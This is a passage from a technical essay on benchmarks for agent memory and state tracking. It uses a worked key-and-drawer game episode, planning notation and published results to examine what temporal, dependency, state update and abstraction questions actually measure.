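The LoCoMo figures compare three memory systems with ChatGPT's memory, which had lost the dates. The *Mem0* paper also tested a model with the whole conversation in its prompt. Overall, a model judge accepted 72.9% of that model's answers, compared with 66.9% for Mem0, 58.1% for LangMem and 48.4% for A-MEM. The paper's scores by question type omit this run, so they don't show whether external memory helped with temporal questions. LangMem's 16.7-point gain over ChatGPT's memory is on a score based on word overlap. With the model judge, the gain shrinks to 1.7 points.

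The losses on games also depend on the model. The table shows temporal accuracy with the log in the prompt and the change in points with each memory system.

| Model | Log in prompt | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64.7% | −13.9 | −7.1 | −11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2% | −12.5 | +2.3 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.1% | −0.6 | +16.0 | +8.6 |

Only Qwen3-32B got worse with all three. Li and colleagues acknowledge that A-MEM can help a stronger model such as GPT-5.1.

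Some of these differences may be noise. The text games have five temporal templates, and the generator uses each at most twice per game, so each system gets at most 150 temporal questions. At that sample size, the difference between two systems that score around 60% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a loss of 7.1 points could easily be chance. The systems also answered different questions, because each was asked about its own episodes. When Li and colleagues limited the questions to the first 50 steps, the changes for Qwen3-32B became +17.0, −0.5 and +0.2. The model's score with the log in the prompt fell from 64.7% to 48.5%, although questions about a shorter stretch should, if anything, be easier.

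"Temporal" also means different things in the two benchmarks. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) describes LoCoMo's 321 temporal questions as involving date normalisation, retrieval by date and reasoning about the order of events. Li and colleagues use temporal templates for questions about order, delays and durations, but classify questions about a single numbered step as "Single-Hop" and questions about what happened some steps after an event as "Multi-Hop".

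The Multi-Hop questions are a better test of whether a memory system has kept the step numbers. Mem0 answered fewer than 9% of them with each of the three models, while the same models with the log in the prompt answered between 26% and 36%. ChatGPT's undated memories failed on LoCoMo in much the same way. These results suggest that whether the memory keeps track of when things happened matters more than whether the history is a conversation or a game.

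### What a right or wrong answer is evidence of

An agent that knows the exact state can act well without being able to say when anything happened. The reverse is also possible. A reader who has the ten numbered actions of the key episode but doesn't understand what keys or drawers do could answer the first four questions in the table of forms, but couldn't explain why the last action failed.

A right answer to a temporal question is therefore evidence that the relevant entries reached the model with their order or numbering intact, but only weak evidence that the model knows the current state. The strength of this evidence also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. A model is unlikely to pick the right step out of a hundred by luck, but three of Li and colleagues' five temporal templates for text games have yes-or-no answers. People who answered from memory got 49.1% of the temporal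 questions right and only 14.1% of the single-step questions.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The system may have lost track of the entry, or it may have found it but counted from a different starting point, included an end point that the answer key leaves out, or mistaken a later occurrence for the first. Even rerunning the question with only the evidence steps won't settle a disagreement about numbering.

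The exceptions are questions whose answers can't be read directly from the log. A model that correctly lists the coin among the things left behind at step 3 must have inferred or guessed that the coin was still in the box.

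## State dependency questions: which actions were possible and why

Zhao and colleagues define AMA-Bench's state dependency questions as checking the preconditions of actions and the dependencies between states. Answering them requires some knowledge of the environment's rules. For example, a reader can say when the agent unlocked a drawer without knowing how locks work, but has to know something about the game's rules to say whether the agent could have opened it earlier.

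### Preconditions and effects

Research on automated planning has a standard notation for such rules, called STRIPS. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, use it to test how well language models reason about planning problems. A state s is the set of facts that are true at some moment. Each action a has three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). The action is applicable in s if

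pre(a) ⊆ s,

and performing it leads to the state

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Everything the action doesn't add or delete stays as it was. Four of the rules in the key game would look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlock drawer with key | in study, key in hand, drawer locked | drawer unlocked | drawer locked |
| open drawer | in study, drawer unlocked, drawer closed | drawer open | drawer closed |
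| put key in box | in kitchen, key in hand, box open | key in box | key in hand |
| put key in drawer | in study, key in hand, drawer open | key in drawer | key in hand |

"Open drawer" could not have succeeded at step 3. In s₂, the state after step 2, the agent was in the kitchen and the drawer was locked, so two of the action's three preconditions were false. Going east made one of them true, but the agent still couldn't have opened the drawer on arrival because it was locked. Step 4 unlocked the drawer, so all three preconditions held at step 5.

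At step 9, the agent was in the study and the drawer was open, but "key in hand" was false because step 7 had deleted it.

The rules also give a method for answering "why". The explanation for a success is the last step that made each precondition true. Opening the drawer depended on step 3 (being in the study) and step 4 (unlocking). Step 4 depended on taking the key at step 2, which depended on opening the box at step 1. The explanation for a failure is the false precondition and the last step that deleted it. But a failure often has more than one correct explanation. For step 9, "it left the key in the kitchen" and "it didn't pick the key up again before going back" are both good answers, and an answer key may contain only one of them.

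### Knowing the rule and knowing the state

To decide whether an action was possible, a reader must know what the action requires and what was true at the time. Mistakes about either can produce the same wrong answer. For example, a reader who overlooked step 7 will say that the agent could put the key in the drawer at step 9. So will a reader who knows that the key is in the kitchen but thinks the game lets the agent put away any object it has seen. A reader who wrongly believes that the drawer has locked itself again will correctly say no, but for the wrong reason. This is a good reason to ask for an explanation as well, as AMA-Bench often does.

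Most rules about keys and drawers are common sense, but the rules of some environments are not. For example, in one planning problem that Kokel and colleagues used, a rover's camera loses its calibration when it takes a picture. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, missed that effect.

*CausGround* (2026) gives some idea of how much an agent can gain from being told the preconditions and effects of actions. Its planner, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B, carried out tasks in a simulated household called VirtualHome. It succeeded at 10.7% of tasks without these rules, 36.0% with preconditions, 38.7% with effects, and 44.0% with both, so more than half the tasks still failed. The version without rules may have differed from the others in additional ways. The three versions with rules used the same model and observations, however, so the improvement from having both kinds of rules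 instead of one does come from the extra rules.

### Questions that supply the state

One of AMA-Bench's computed BabyAI questions states that the agent's inventory is empty at step 6, then asks whether the agent can execute "drop" at step 7, and why or why not. The reference answer is no, because the agent has nothing to drop. Answering doesn't require the log, since the question gives the state and the rule is obvious.

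Without the background, the question is just "At step 7, can the agent execute the 'drop' action?" To answer it, the reader has to work out what the agent was holding after step 6 by finding every earlier attempt to pick something up or put it down and deciding whether it worked. The pickup at step 4 apparently failed, but the benchmark's own program seems to have counted it as a success. A reader who makes the same mistake will probably say that the agent can drop the item, but would have answered correctly with the background.

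The faulty TextWorld question about the teal keycard also gives the state before asking about the action. These are the only two computed dependency questions Zhao and colleagues print. Their ratio of question types implies about 300 such questions, and they don't report how many include the state.

Supplying the state can be useful as a control. If a model gets the "drop" question wrong even when given the state, it probably doesn't know the rule or can't apply it. If it fails only when the state is missing, it has trouble working out the state. An experimenter needs both versions to tell these cases apart, but a benchmark for state tracking should count only the version without the state.

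Leaving out the background isn't always enough, because the log may contain the outcome. At step 9 of the key episode, the game replies "You are not carrying the key." A reader can copy that. It is harder to answer a question about an action that the agent never tried:

| Question | What is enough to answer it |
|---|---|
| After step 8, the agent is not carrying the key. Can it put the key in the drawer at step 9? | The question and the rule |
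| Could the agent put the key in the drawer at step 9? | The game's reply at step 9 |
| Could the agent have put the key in the drawer at step 6, instead of going west? | The rule and the state after step 5 |

The answer to the question about step 6 is yes, because the agent had taken the key at step 2 and not put it down, entered the study at step 3, and opened the drawer at step 5. No single observation contains all of this. A model could still guess the answer, and researchers can measure how often such guesses are correct by withholding the log.

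### What a log can show about causes

Zhao and colleagues report scores on these questions under "Causal Inference", but a log alone can't establish causal claims of this kind. It records what followed what in a single run, while the question about step 6 concerns something that never happened. One can answer it by restoring the game to its state after step 5 and trying the action, or by applying the rules, if one has good reason to trust them. A benchmark maker with a backend can do either. The people who wrote AMA-Bench's questions about real agent logs had only the text and their own knowledge of how such environments behave.

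The episode with the key doesn't establish what opening the drawer requires, because the agent opened it only once. At that moment the drawer was unlocked, the agent was holding the key, and the box in the kitchen was open. Based on the log alone, any of these conditions could have been necessary. Readers dismiss the open box because they already know how drawers work.

Programs that learn rules from records have a similar problem. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) describes a system that learns preconditions and effects from recorded transitions, all of which involve applicable actions. In one variant, a neural network predicts an action's effects from the current state. Predicting preconditions the same way would have a trivial solution, which is to allow every action. Ruling that out would require examples of actions that were not applicable.

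Agent logs have an advantage for these questions because agents often fail, and a failed action can reveal a precondition. In AMA-Bench's TextWorld example, the game effectively states the precondition when it replies that the agent needs to take the lampshade first. The benchmark's household logs are expert demonstrations, so they probably contain fewer such replies.

Unlike a reader of a finished log, a system that can still act can run experiments instead of waiting for an informative failure. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a system that learns its rules by trying actions in the environment. The evaluation checks separately whether the learned rules predict which actions are applicable and whether they predict what will change.

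The same limit applies to the "causality graph" in AMA-Agent, Zhao and colleagues' memory system. A language model reads each action with the observations before and after it, and extracts dependencies between states. Those dependencies are the model's judgement, and nobody tests them by rerunning the environment. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues print for building this memory has instructions to extract commands, values, errors and state changes, but not dependencies. The prompt for the graph search lets the model request steps just before or after a given step.

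Replacing the graph with an ordinary similarity index lowered accuracy on dependency questions from 61% to 48%. Accuracy fell about as much on temporal questions (62% to 48%) and more on state update questions (53% to 36%). If the graph helped mainly by supplying causal information, one would expect the largest drop on dependency questions. A simpler explanation is that the graph preserves more of the log's detail.

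Some dependency questions require much more inference beyond the log than others. Whether the agent had the key at step 9 is a single fact that a program can check. But an answer to the GitLab question about the "Most stars" ordering must explain both why keyword search failed and what state was required instead. According to the reference answer, the agent needed to stay on the Explore page with "Most stars" selected.

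The log shows the searches and a "Most stars" link on the Explore page. How GitLab's search works and what the agent should have done are the annotator's interpretation, though a sensible one. But the agent was also typing new search terms onto the end of old ones, which would have spoiled some of the searches anyway. A model that gave the combined search terms as the reason would be citing something that happened in the episode, yet the judge might well mark it wrong.

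Saying that an action or fact was "required" is an even stronger claim. Planning researchers use the term "landmark" for a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan. Having the key in hand is a landmark in the key game. Showing that being on the Explore page is a landmark for the GitLab task would mean ruling out every other route, such as another page with a sort menu, and a log of one failed attempt isn't enough to do that. Landmarks are difficult to establish even with a complete set of rules. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the landmark answers in ACPBench Hard and proved that a fact listed as a non-landmark was a landmark.

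### Are preconditions harder than effects?

Tests built on formal planning problems mostly avoid arguments about interpretation because the rules are explicit. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of ACPBench Hard, uses templates to translate thirteen planning domains into English from PDDL, a formal language for actions and their rules. Each question describes the domain and the current state, and a program computes the answer. In one example, a ferry is at location l0 with a car on board, and the question is whether it can travel from l1 to l0. It can't, because it isn't at l1.

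Like the BabyAI question about "drop", ACPBench questions supply the state, so a question about a single action tests whether the model knows the rules and can apply them. ACPBench used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and ACPBench Hard uses open-ended ones. For applicability, the model has to list every action that is possible in the state. For effects, it has to list every fact that an action would make true and every fact it would make false. For example, loading a package into a truck makes it true that the package is in the truck and false that it is at its old location. In both tasks, one missing or extra item makes the whole answer wrong.

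| Model | Format | Applicability | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 96.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | Multiple choice | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| o1-preview | Yes or no | 93.1% | 97.7% |
| o1-preview | Multiple choice | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | Open | 25% | 78% |
| o1-preview | Open | 44% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 39.2% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Open | 35.4% | 77.7% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The last two rows come from Huang and colleagues, who tested only models with publicly available weights, and stronger models may do much better. In both generations, applicability is far harder than effects in the open format, but the two are about equally hard when the question names the candidate actions.

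Huang and colleagues also compared open questions with yes-or-no questions. Overall accuracy on open questions was 15.5% for applicability and 46.0% for effects, a gap of about 30 points. On yes-or-no questions it was 81.7% and 85.3%, a gap of less than 4 points. The gap shrinks partly because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right.

Most of the difficulty seems to come from having to produce a complete list. Suppose a model judges each possible action correctly 97% of the time, roughly GPT-4o's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and that its errors are independent. With 45 actions to consider, it would get the whole list right with probability 0.97⁴⁵, or about 25%, which is also GPT-4o's score. The number 45 is only an illustration. Listing an action's effects offers fewer chances for error because an action usually changes just a few facts. Kokel and colleagues estimate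 that o1-preview's score would rise from 44% to 57% if incomplete lists with no invented actions earned partial credit.

The English descriptions leave some rules vague, but this explains only some of the errors. When Kokel and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V3 the formal PDDL version, its score rose from 21% to 32% on applicability and from 76% to 88% on effects. Even with the full state and the exact rules, it got about two thirds of the applicability lists wrong.

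Another task in ACPBench Hard is closer to reading a log. The model receives a starting state and a sequence of actions and must name the first action that can't be performed, so it has to update the state as it goes. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B both scored 93.1%, far above their scores for listing the possible actions in a single state. The task may be easier than it looks, because the program makes the faulty sequence by swapping a random inapplicable action into a valid plan, where it can look out of place. o1-preview scored only 26%, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one in either direction, so it may often have found the right action and miscounted its position.

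*ActionReasoningBench*, from a team including Baral and Son (2024), also requires tracking. Its questions cover whether the actions in a sequence can be executed and what effects they have. Kokel and colleagues point out that this makes the source of an error harder to pinpoint. They also consider its use of a language model to grade free-form answers less robust than ACPBench Hard's symbolic checks.

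Huang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B write a program that encodes each problem and computes the answer. In principle, the program could provide the representation of the rules that a log lacks. Accuracy fell from 39.2% to 27.7% on applicability and from 76.2% to 13.1% on effects, mostly because the programs misrepresented the problem or enumerated it incorrectly. When a program's computation was correct, the final answer was always correct too.

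The dependency questions printed in AMA-Bench ask about a particular action or event, not for a list of every possible action, so the low scores on open applicability questions are a poor guide to how well models answer them. The yes-or-no results are more relevant, and they suggest that even 2024 models could usually check a familiar precondition once they had the state. Working out that state from a long log is probably harder.

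## State update questions: what changed and what is true now

A state update question asks where the key was at step 6 or how it got there, whereas a dependency question asks whether the agent could have put the key in the drawer at that step. Zhao and colleagues define the state update type as tracking updates to states, including explicit observations and hidden states.

A reader can work out the state one step at a time with an update rule,

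sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ),

which takes the state after the previous step, the new action and the new observation, and returns the new state. The environment's own transition rule makes no use of the observation. The reader needs it, because actions can fail. At step 7 of the key episode, U moves the key from the agent's hand to the box. At step 9, the game replies that the agent isn't carrying the key, so U changes nothing. An observation can also add a fact that was true all along, as step 1 does with the coin. The s in this rule is therefore the reader's account of the state, which may be incomplete or wrong.

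### Four things to ask about a change

| What the question asks for | Question about the key episode | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value at a step | Where is the key after step 6? | In the agent's hand |
| Difference between two steps | How does the state after step 7 differ from the state after step 1? | The drawer is now unlocked and open. |
| Full history | How did the key's location change? | From the box to the hand (step 2), then back to the box (step 7) |
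| Unseen state | Where is the coin after step 8? | In the kitchen box |

The key moved twice between step 1 and step 7 but ended up where it started, so it belongs in an answer about what happened between those steps but not in an answer about what differs between them. A memory system that overwrites old values can report where the key is now, but it can't answer either question. A system that stores only changes has trouble reporting where the coin is, because the coin never moved.

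The coin is an example of persistence. The whole observation at step 8 is "Study", which is enough to update the agent's location. At least five other facts still hold, and the reader has to carry each one forward from an earlier step: the coin is in the box (step 1), the box is open (step 1), the drawer is unlocked (step 4), the drawer is open (step 5) and the key is in the box (step 7). Most logs are like this, because an environment usually reports only what an action did or what is in view.

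Under planning rules, a fact stays true until an action changes it, but the reader has to decide how far to trust this in a real log. A coin in a single-player game will stay in its box, but other people may edit a web page between two visits, so the reader can only say what the page contained when the agent last loaded it.

### When the latest mention is wrong

An easy shortcut for answering questions about current values is to find the last place where the log mentions the thing and give the value stated there. This gives the right answer for the coin but the wrong one for the key, because the last location mentioned for the key is the drawer, and the attempt to put it there failed.

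Reverted changes, like failed actions, can make the current state hard to track. Suppose a coding agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, runs some tests, and then restores the file to its previous version. The restore command contains neither number, so the latest timeout in the log is 60 even though the file's actual timeout is 30. To know that, a reader must understand the command and remember the older value.

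A value can also become outdated when something it depends on changes. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants 10 snack packs a week and works out that two weeks will take 20. The shopper later cuts the weekly amount to 7, then asks how many packs to order for a two-week school trip. The answer is 14, which appears nowhere in the conversation, and the only two-week total that does appear is the outdated 20.

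A partial overwrite causes a different error. If a settings file has lines for a host, a port and a timeout, and the agent replaces only the port, the latest mention of the file's contents includes only one of its three lines. To say what the file contains, the reader has to combine that line with the other two, which may have last appeared hundreds of steps earlier.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a reader gets each update right with probability p, makes errors independently, and never recovers from one. After n updates, the reader's state is still correct with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is about 61% after 50 updates and 37% after 100. The same reader would be right 99% of the time on questions that need only a single lookup.

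By the same arithmetic, the GPT-3.5 models' score after seven operations in Kim and Schuster's boxes test corresponds to about 82% accuracy per operation.

The number of updates a reader must get right in a row, n, is usually much smaller than the number of steps in the log. When the key moves, its new location replaces the old one, so a reader needs only the last successful move. Errors build up when each value depends on the one before, as with a running count or a file that the agent edits piece by piece. Even then, a complete observation corrects earlier mistakes. If the agent rereads the whole file after every ten edits, the reader has to get at most ten edits in a row right, which happens 90% of the time.

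It is also doubtful that errors are independent, because a reader who misunderstands a command will probably get it wrong every time. If errors cluster, the share of logs read without error will be higher than pⁿ, and the remaining logs will have several errors each. If Tang and colleagues are right about the boxes task, models may not update the state step by step at all.

### Replaying edits to a file

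Coding logs are well suited to questions about accumulated changes because each edit command contains the exact text to remove and the exact text to insert. *TrajLong* turns such logs into training data, and the same method could also be used to build a test.

For each file, a program first looks for an anchor, a point where the log contains the file's complete contents. This can be a command that writes the whole file, or a read that demonstrably returned all of it. The program then replays each edit in order, counting an edit only if the log explicitly shows that it succeeded and the text to replace has one unambiguous match. When the agent later reads the whole file, the program compares that text with its own reconstruction. If they differ, or if the program can't replay an edit, it abandons that stretch of the log and waits for a new anchor.

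*Snapshot* questions ask for the complete contents of a file just before or after a given edit, at the end of the history, or as they would be with the last few edits undone. Agents often reread a file after changing it, and that read would put the full answer in the log. For these questions, the program therefore cuts the log just before the next successful read of the file, even a partial one.

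*Provenance* questions ask which operation last wrote, first introduced or removed a piece of text. The answer is a type of operation and a number, such as the file's second edit. The program doesn't cut the log for these questions, because a later read shows what the file contains but not which edit put it there.

In one example, an agent adds font-size controls to an application. Its first edit to a style file inserts a block that sets two font sizes to 12 pixels, and its second makes the page's main text use one of them. The question is which operation last wrote the block. The answer is the first edit, because the second changed the file but not the block. Another question is when a fragment first appeared in a different file. The agent's first read of that file already shows the fragment, so it was there from the start. A reader who assumes the fragment was created when it was first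 mentioned would get this wrong.

These questions vary a lot in how much tracking they require. If the agent has just written a whole file, answering a snapshot question only requires copying it, but if the agent has made twenty small edits to the file, answering requires merging all of them. *TrajLong* records the number of successful changes behind each question, so a test could report the two cases separately.

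The method keeps a question only if a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, answers it correctly from the log. This removes many faulty questions, but also sound ones that were too hard for the model. The filter makes sense for training data, but in a test it would inflate scores, particularly those of DeepSeek's own systems.

### Scoring outdated answers separately

An ordinary benchmark counts "20 packs" and "I don't know" as equally wrong, although only the first suggests that the system relied on an outdated value. Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench to tell these errors apart. It uses conversations spread over many sessions instead of tool logs, so no actions fail and people state the relevant facts outright. They also state which facts depend on which, as the shopper does in working out the total, so answering the questions doesn't require knowing an environment's rules.

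The benchmark has 234 scenarios about shopping, personal finance and research projects. Of these, 190 are short, with about 165 turns and one question each. The other 44 have about 600 turns each and combine three separate problems, which brings the benchmark's total to 322 scored questions. Even the long scenarios are only about 7,000 to 15,000 tokens, far less than current models can take in a prompt.

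Each scenario starts as a small program of operations such as "declare a rule", "update a value" and "retract a commitment". Replaying the program gives the correct answer. Fan and colleagues also wrote simple rule-based readers, each of which follows one flawed rule, such as taking the most recent mention, taking the value mentioned most often, or repeating a stated total without recalculating it. A scenario becomes a test when at least one of these readers gives a different answer from the full replay. That reader's answer becomes the trap answer, and its flawed rule defines the type of failure.

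| Type | What goes wrong | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The reader keeps an earlier commitment after the value behind it has changed. | 116 |
| Sequence | The reader repeats a calculated value after one of its inputs has changed. | 72 |
| Salience | The reader picks the option that people mention most. | 51 |
| Compound | Several of these problems interact. | 44 |
| Anti-trap | The reader drops a value that still holds. | 39 |

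The snack pack example is a sequence question. In an example of a status question, a user sets a rule that quarterly bonuses under $1,900 stay in the checking account and those over $6,200 go into a retirement account. A bonus of $7,017 arrives, and the user talks at length about putting it into retirement. The next bonus is $1,517, and the user asks, "I'll max the Roth contribution like last time, right?" Under the rule, this bonus should stay in checking.

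A language model turned each program into natural dialogue, and a script checked that every important fact appeared in the right session. The systems under test write their own answers without seeing the options. A model judge classifies each answer as matching the correct value, the trap answer, another plausible option or none of them.

These results use DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the answering model. The last column is calculated from Fan and colleagues' scores for each type.

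| System | Correct | Trap answer | Correct, leaving out anti-trap questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 14.9% | 64.0% | 8.1% |
| Mem0 | 17.7% | 59.9% | 7.1% |
| A-MEM | 19.9% | 56.2% | 9.5% |
| Similarity search | 20.5% | 55.0% | 9.5% |
| StateMem | 36.3% | 49.1% | 29.3% |

Similarity search did best among the existing approaches, which don't include Fan and colleagues' own system, StateMem. Similarity search got all 39 anti-trap questions right and none of the 51 salience questions. A system that never updates anything will do well on anti-trap questions, so the overall scores are inflated for the systems that track state least.

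The low scores partly result from how Fan and colleagues chose the scenarios. To make sure each question was answerable, they required a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer correctly in at least two thirds of its attempts when it saw only the relevant sessions. They also required a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to give the trap answer in at least three fifths of its attempts when it saw the full conversation. The anti-trap questions served as a control group, and the weaker model had to answer those correctly. Because the other questions were chosen to be ones that a model often got wrong, the benchmark is useful for comparing systems but doesn't show how often models make these errors in ordinary conversations. Fan and colleagues also tested only small and mid-sized models, with reasoning turned off, so the strongest current models may do far better.

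StateMem splits each turn into separate facts and marks the ones that later turns replace. It also flags values whose inputs have changed and prompts the model to recalculate them. Extracting facts without marking the replaced ones gave 17.4%, and marking them raised this to 29.8%. The flags added nothing overall, as the full system scored 37.3% without them. Fan and colleagues designed StateMem to counter the same errors that define the traps, so they treat its lead as an upper bound. On LongMemEval, an existing benchmark about long chat histories, StateMem scored 65.6%, and the same model with the whole history in its prompt scored 66.6%.

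A second experiment suggests that the model could work out most of these states if its prompt told it how. On a sample of 60 questions, six memory and search systems scored between 1.7% and 33.3% on their own. Fan and colleagues then gave the model the full conversation as well and told it to summarise the relevant information before answering, which raised the scores to between 43.3% and 56.7%. When they instead told it to list every relevant change in order, with turn numbers, and then apply rules such as "later supersedes earlier", the scores were between 68.3% and 75.0%. These figures aren't comparable with the table because the sample has a larger share of anti-trap questions than the full benchmark. The rules also match the traps closely. Still, the model and the conversations were the same under both instructions, so having the facts in the prompt was clearly not enough for the model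 to use them properly.

### Errors with all the evidence supplied

Fan and colleagues also looked for this kind of error in LongMemEval, using a version that gives the model every session it needs, so no failure can be due to a bad search. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two model judges, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o, sorted the failures by cause, and both attributed 16 of the 36 (44%) to what Fan and colleagues call "state drift", or acting on a stale or incomplete version of the state. Of the others, 10 were answers to questions the model should have declined, 9 had the wrong form and 1 was a reasoning error.

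Because that definition includes the word "incomplete", it also covers omissions. In the case Fan and colleagues describe in detail, a user has mentioned three fish tanks, one of them only in passing, and asks how many there are. The model answers two, which misses a tank but doesn't use an outdated value. Only 2 of the 8 failures on questions about updated facts counted as drift, compared with 10 of the 14 on questions that combine several sessions. The figure of 16 therefore probably includes many omissions, and it is weak evidence about outdated values in particular.

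The judges often disagreed about which failures belonged in the category. DeepSeek-V4 put 23 there and GPT-4o put 20, but they gave the same verdict on only 25 of the 36. Cohen's κ was 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fan and colleagues sensibly counted only the 16 cases that both judges labelled as drift, but even that figure may be too high. Two people labelled twelve failures from several benchmarks, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed, and found drift in 8% and 25% of the cases, while the model judge found it in 50%.

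### Changes that undermine other facts

The snack-pack total depends on one other value, but a change can also affect a whole series of conclusions. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with StateChangeBench, a set of 50 short cases. In one case, an order has the address 12 Elm Street. Someone has printed a courier label from that address, estimated a Thursday delivery from the label's route, and queued an email telling Lena when the parcel will arrive. The order also includes a gift note. A new message then asks for delivery to 88 Oak Avenue.

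The label, the estimate and the email are no longer reliable, even though the message doesn't mention them. The answer key marks them as stale at depths one, two and three, counting the links from the address, and doesn't mark the gift note as stale.

"Stale" has a slightly different meaning here than in a question about a file or a key. Elm Street is still printed on the label, but no one should use that address anymore. Reasoning in an agent's log can become stale in the same way. If the agent in the key episode had written "one more action will finish the task" at step 5, that would have been true until the agent went west at step 6.

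Wang and colleagues use F1 to score whether each system drops the right downstream facts, which penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped facts. All systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1% | 47.2% | 30.8% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 72.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% |
| CUPMem | 75.8% | 62.9% | 49.1% |
| StateGraph | 82.7% | 79.3% | 75.1% |

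Wang and colleagues propose a system called StateGraph. They also reimplemented CUPMem, an earlier system that looks for the effects of a change. StateGraph records which facts support which others, and tests each suspected link by asking a language model whether the second fact would still hold if the first did not. Without that test, the share of sound facts that StateGraph wrongly dropped rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. 17 of the 50 cases check for this error, for example by including a conclusion that has a second, independent source of support.

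Scores drop with depth, as expected if each link gives a system another chance to go wrong, but the benchmark is too small to measure the drop well. Wang and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and ran no significance tests. They no longer have records of how many times they ran each system or how many cases had a second annotator. Where a case had two annotators, they agreed fully on depth but only moderately on the type of dependency (κ = 0.56).

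The 15 cases at depth 1 have one downstream fact each, so a single fact changes recall by about 7 points in one run. StateGraph leads CUPMem by 6.9 points at that depth. At depth 3 or more, it leads by 26 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the 30 or so facts behind that figure belong to only ten chains, and a system that misses the first link in a chain will often miss the rest.

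## State abstraction questions: summarising an episode

State abstraction questions require a summary of an episode, or one element of that summary, such as the strategy the agent followed or the reason it failed. There are many good ways to summarise an episode, whereas a question about where the key is has one right answer. Zhao and colleagues define the type as filtering out redundant content while extracting "precise and condensed key information". The definition doesn't specify the purpose for which information counts as key, and a good summary for one purpose can be useless for another.

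### Two questions about the key episode

To explain well why the episode failed, a reader has to compare the task with the state after each step and notice that the agent needed only one more action after step 5 but carried the key away instead. Copying the game's last reply, "You are not carrying the key", would give little information about where the attempt went wrong. The log doesn't include the agent's reasoning, so "it forgot about the drawer" would be a guess.

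*ProbeAgent* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agents' failures, divides an explanation into the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurs, the condition that triggers it, and a correction. In the key episode, the missing action is putting the key in the drawer, the point is just after the agent opens the drawer, and the correction is to put the key there before leaving the study. The trigger is harder to identify because we can't tell from a single log whether the agent would walk away from any open drawer or only this one. A failed run can also contain several errors, and putting the key in the box could count as a second one here.

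One way to answer a question about which steps undid earlier progress is to calculate, after each step, the minimum number of actions still needed to complete the task.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions still needed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The number rises at steps 6, 7 and 8. Step 8 is easy to miss because it returns the agent to the study, where it has to end up, but the key is now in the kitchen and the agent would have to go back for it. A reader might reasonably answer "steps 6 and 7" instead, because step 6 reversed step 3 (entering the study), step 7 reversed step 2 (taking the key), and step 8 reversed nothing useful. Both answers require the full state after every step and the rules of the game, and they differ only in what "undid" means.

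### Two meanings of abstraction

"State abstraction" already had a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards. There it means sorting states into groups, so that a learner or planner can treat all the states in a group alike. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought several versions of this idea into one framework. (An MDP is a POMDP in which the agent can see the state.)

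Write φ(s) for the group that contains state s. Under the strictest version, φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies that for every action a and every group G,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ_{s′∈G} T(s₁, a, s′) = Σ_{s′∈G} T(s₂, a, s′),

where R is the reward and T the chance of moving to state s′. In words, two states may share a group only if each action earns the same reward in both and is equally likely to lead to any given group. A looser version requires only that Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action, where Q\* is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The loosest requires only that some action be the best choice in every state of the group. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Li, Walsh and Littman proved that four of their five types preserve the optimal policy.

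In the key game, two states that differ only in whether the coin is in the box or in the agent's hand can share a group even under the strictest version, because the coin doesn't affect the task. The loosest version also allows the states after steps 2 and 6 to share a group, because both times the agent is in the kitchen holding the key and should go east. But the drawer is locked after step 2 and open after step 6. If finishing sooner earns more reward, the two states have different values of Q\*, and the stricter versions put them in different groups.

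These definitions give a test that AMA-Bench's definition lacks. The summary "The agent took the key from the box, went to the study, and unlocked and opened the drawer" is an accurate list of milestones after both step 5 and step 8. But the agent should put the key in the drawer after step 5 and go back to the kitchen after step 8, so a summary that is the same at both points omits information the agent needs.

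A summary can also contain enough information to finish the task without describing what happened in the episode. For example, "The agent is in the study, the drawer is open, and the key is in the open box in the kitchen" contains no milestones and doesn't explain the failure. The same summary would fit an agent that had just started the game in that position.

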